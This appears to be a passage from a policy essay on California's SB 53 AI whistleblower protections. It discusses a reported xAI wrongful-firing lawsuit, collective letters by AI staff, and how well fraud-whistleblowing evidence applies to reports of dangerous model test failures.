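No lawsuit under SB 53's own whistleblower section appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The best-known case by a former AI employee rests on older law. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026 (date from Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders. Neither company had responded publicly when the story appeared.

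Kim was fired before SB 53 took effect, so he has to connect his warnings to illegal conduct. He says he told xAI that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A court may have to decide whether a warning about future violations is enough. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also reports an allegation that Ba misrepresented a model's metrics to avoid an audit required in the EU. That sounds more like an ordinary violation, but California's general whistleblower law refers to state, federal and local rules, not foreign ones. SB 53 would also have let Kim argue that he was warning of a catastrophic danger, if he counted as a covered employee.

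The lack of SB 53 cases is weak evidence about how often developers retaliate. Lawsuits take time to prepare, arbitration and settlements can keep a dispute private, and California's first yearly totals of reports are not due until 2027.

AI staff have been much more willing to speak publicly about risk in general. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July. A company can't easily dismiss 1,300 people, and nobody has to reveal a confidential test result to sign a letter. Someone who reports an undisclosed model risk alone is easier to dismiss and may have to reveal confidential results.

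Outsiders can also sue once an incident is public. In November 2026, four campaign groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against five AI developers. The opening of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press reports of cyberattacks and other incidents. The groups could not have used A's result, because nobody outside the developer and B's firm knew of it.

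### How far the evidence applies to AI

Fraud usually leaves records and victims. An investigator can compare the accounts with bank statements, and investors can work out what they lost. The omission in the invented case is fairly similar, because an official could compare the test log with the published safety report. Research on fraud is therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen when staff report misleading safety claims.

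Evidence from fraud cases is a poor guide to whether protections work for reports that warn only of danger. Suppose one employee thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use the developer's model to attack a power grid within a year, and a colleague puts the chance at 0.1%. A year without an attack would tell us little about who was right. If the developer repairs the safeguards because of the first employee's warning, researchers will have no attack, fine or victim to count, even though the warning may have done more good than a tip about fraud.

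A report of a failed model test is easier to check than a report of fraud, because investigators can repeat the test if the developer has kept that version of the model. If an official ran A's test 100 times and the safeguards failed in 30 of them, nobody could plausibly claim that the original result was made up. The developer could still argue that the simulated grid was unrealistic.

Retaliation may also be worse than in the fraud studies, since fewer people know each secret and fewer companies can offer a comparable job. The effects on enforcement that Call and colleagues found depend on regulators who have experience with these cases and can impose heavy penalties. California's attorney general so far has little experience with them and little power to impose such penalties.

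Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws need, which could include evidence about whistleblowing. SB 53 took effect in California a year before the laws in New York and Illinois, so researchers could compare staff surveys across the three states, although many staff work for the same few companies and the first comparison would be small. Each attorney general could also publish how many reports led officials to repeat a test, how many of those tests confirmed the danger, and whether the developer then changed its safeguards. These figures would include warnings that prevented harm, which a count of fines and lawsuits leaves out.
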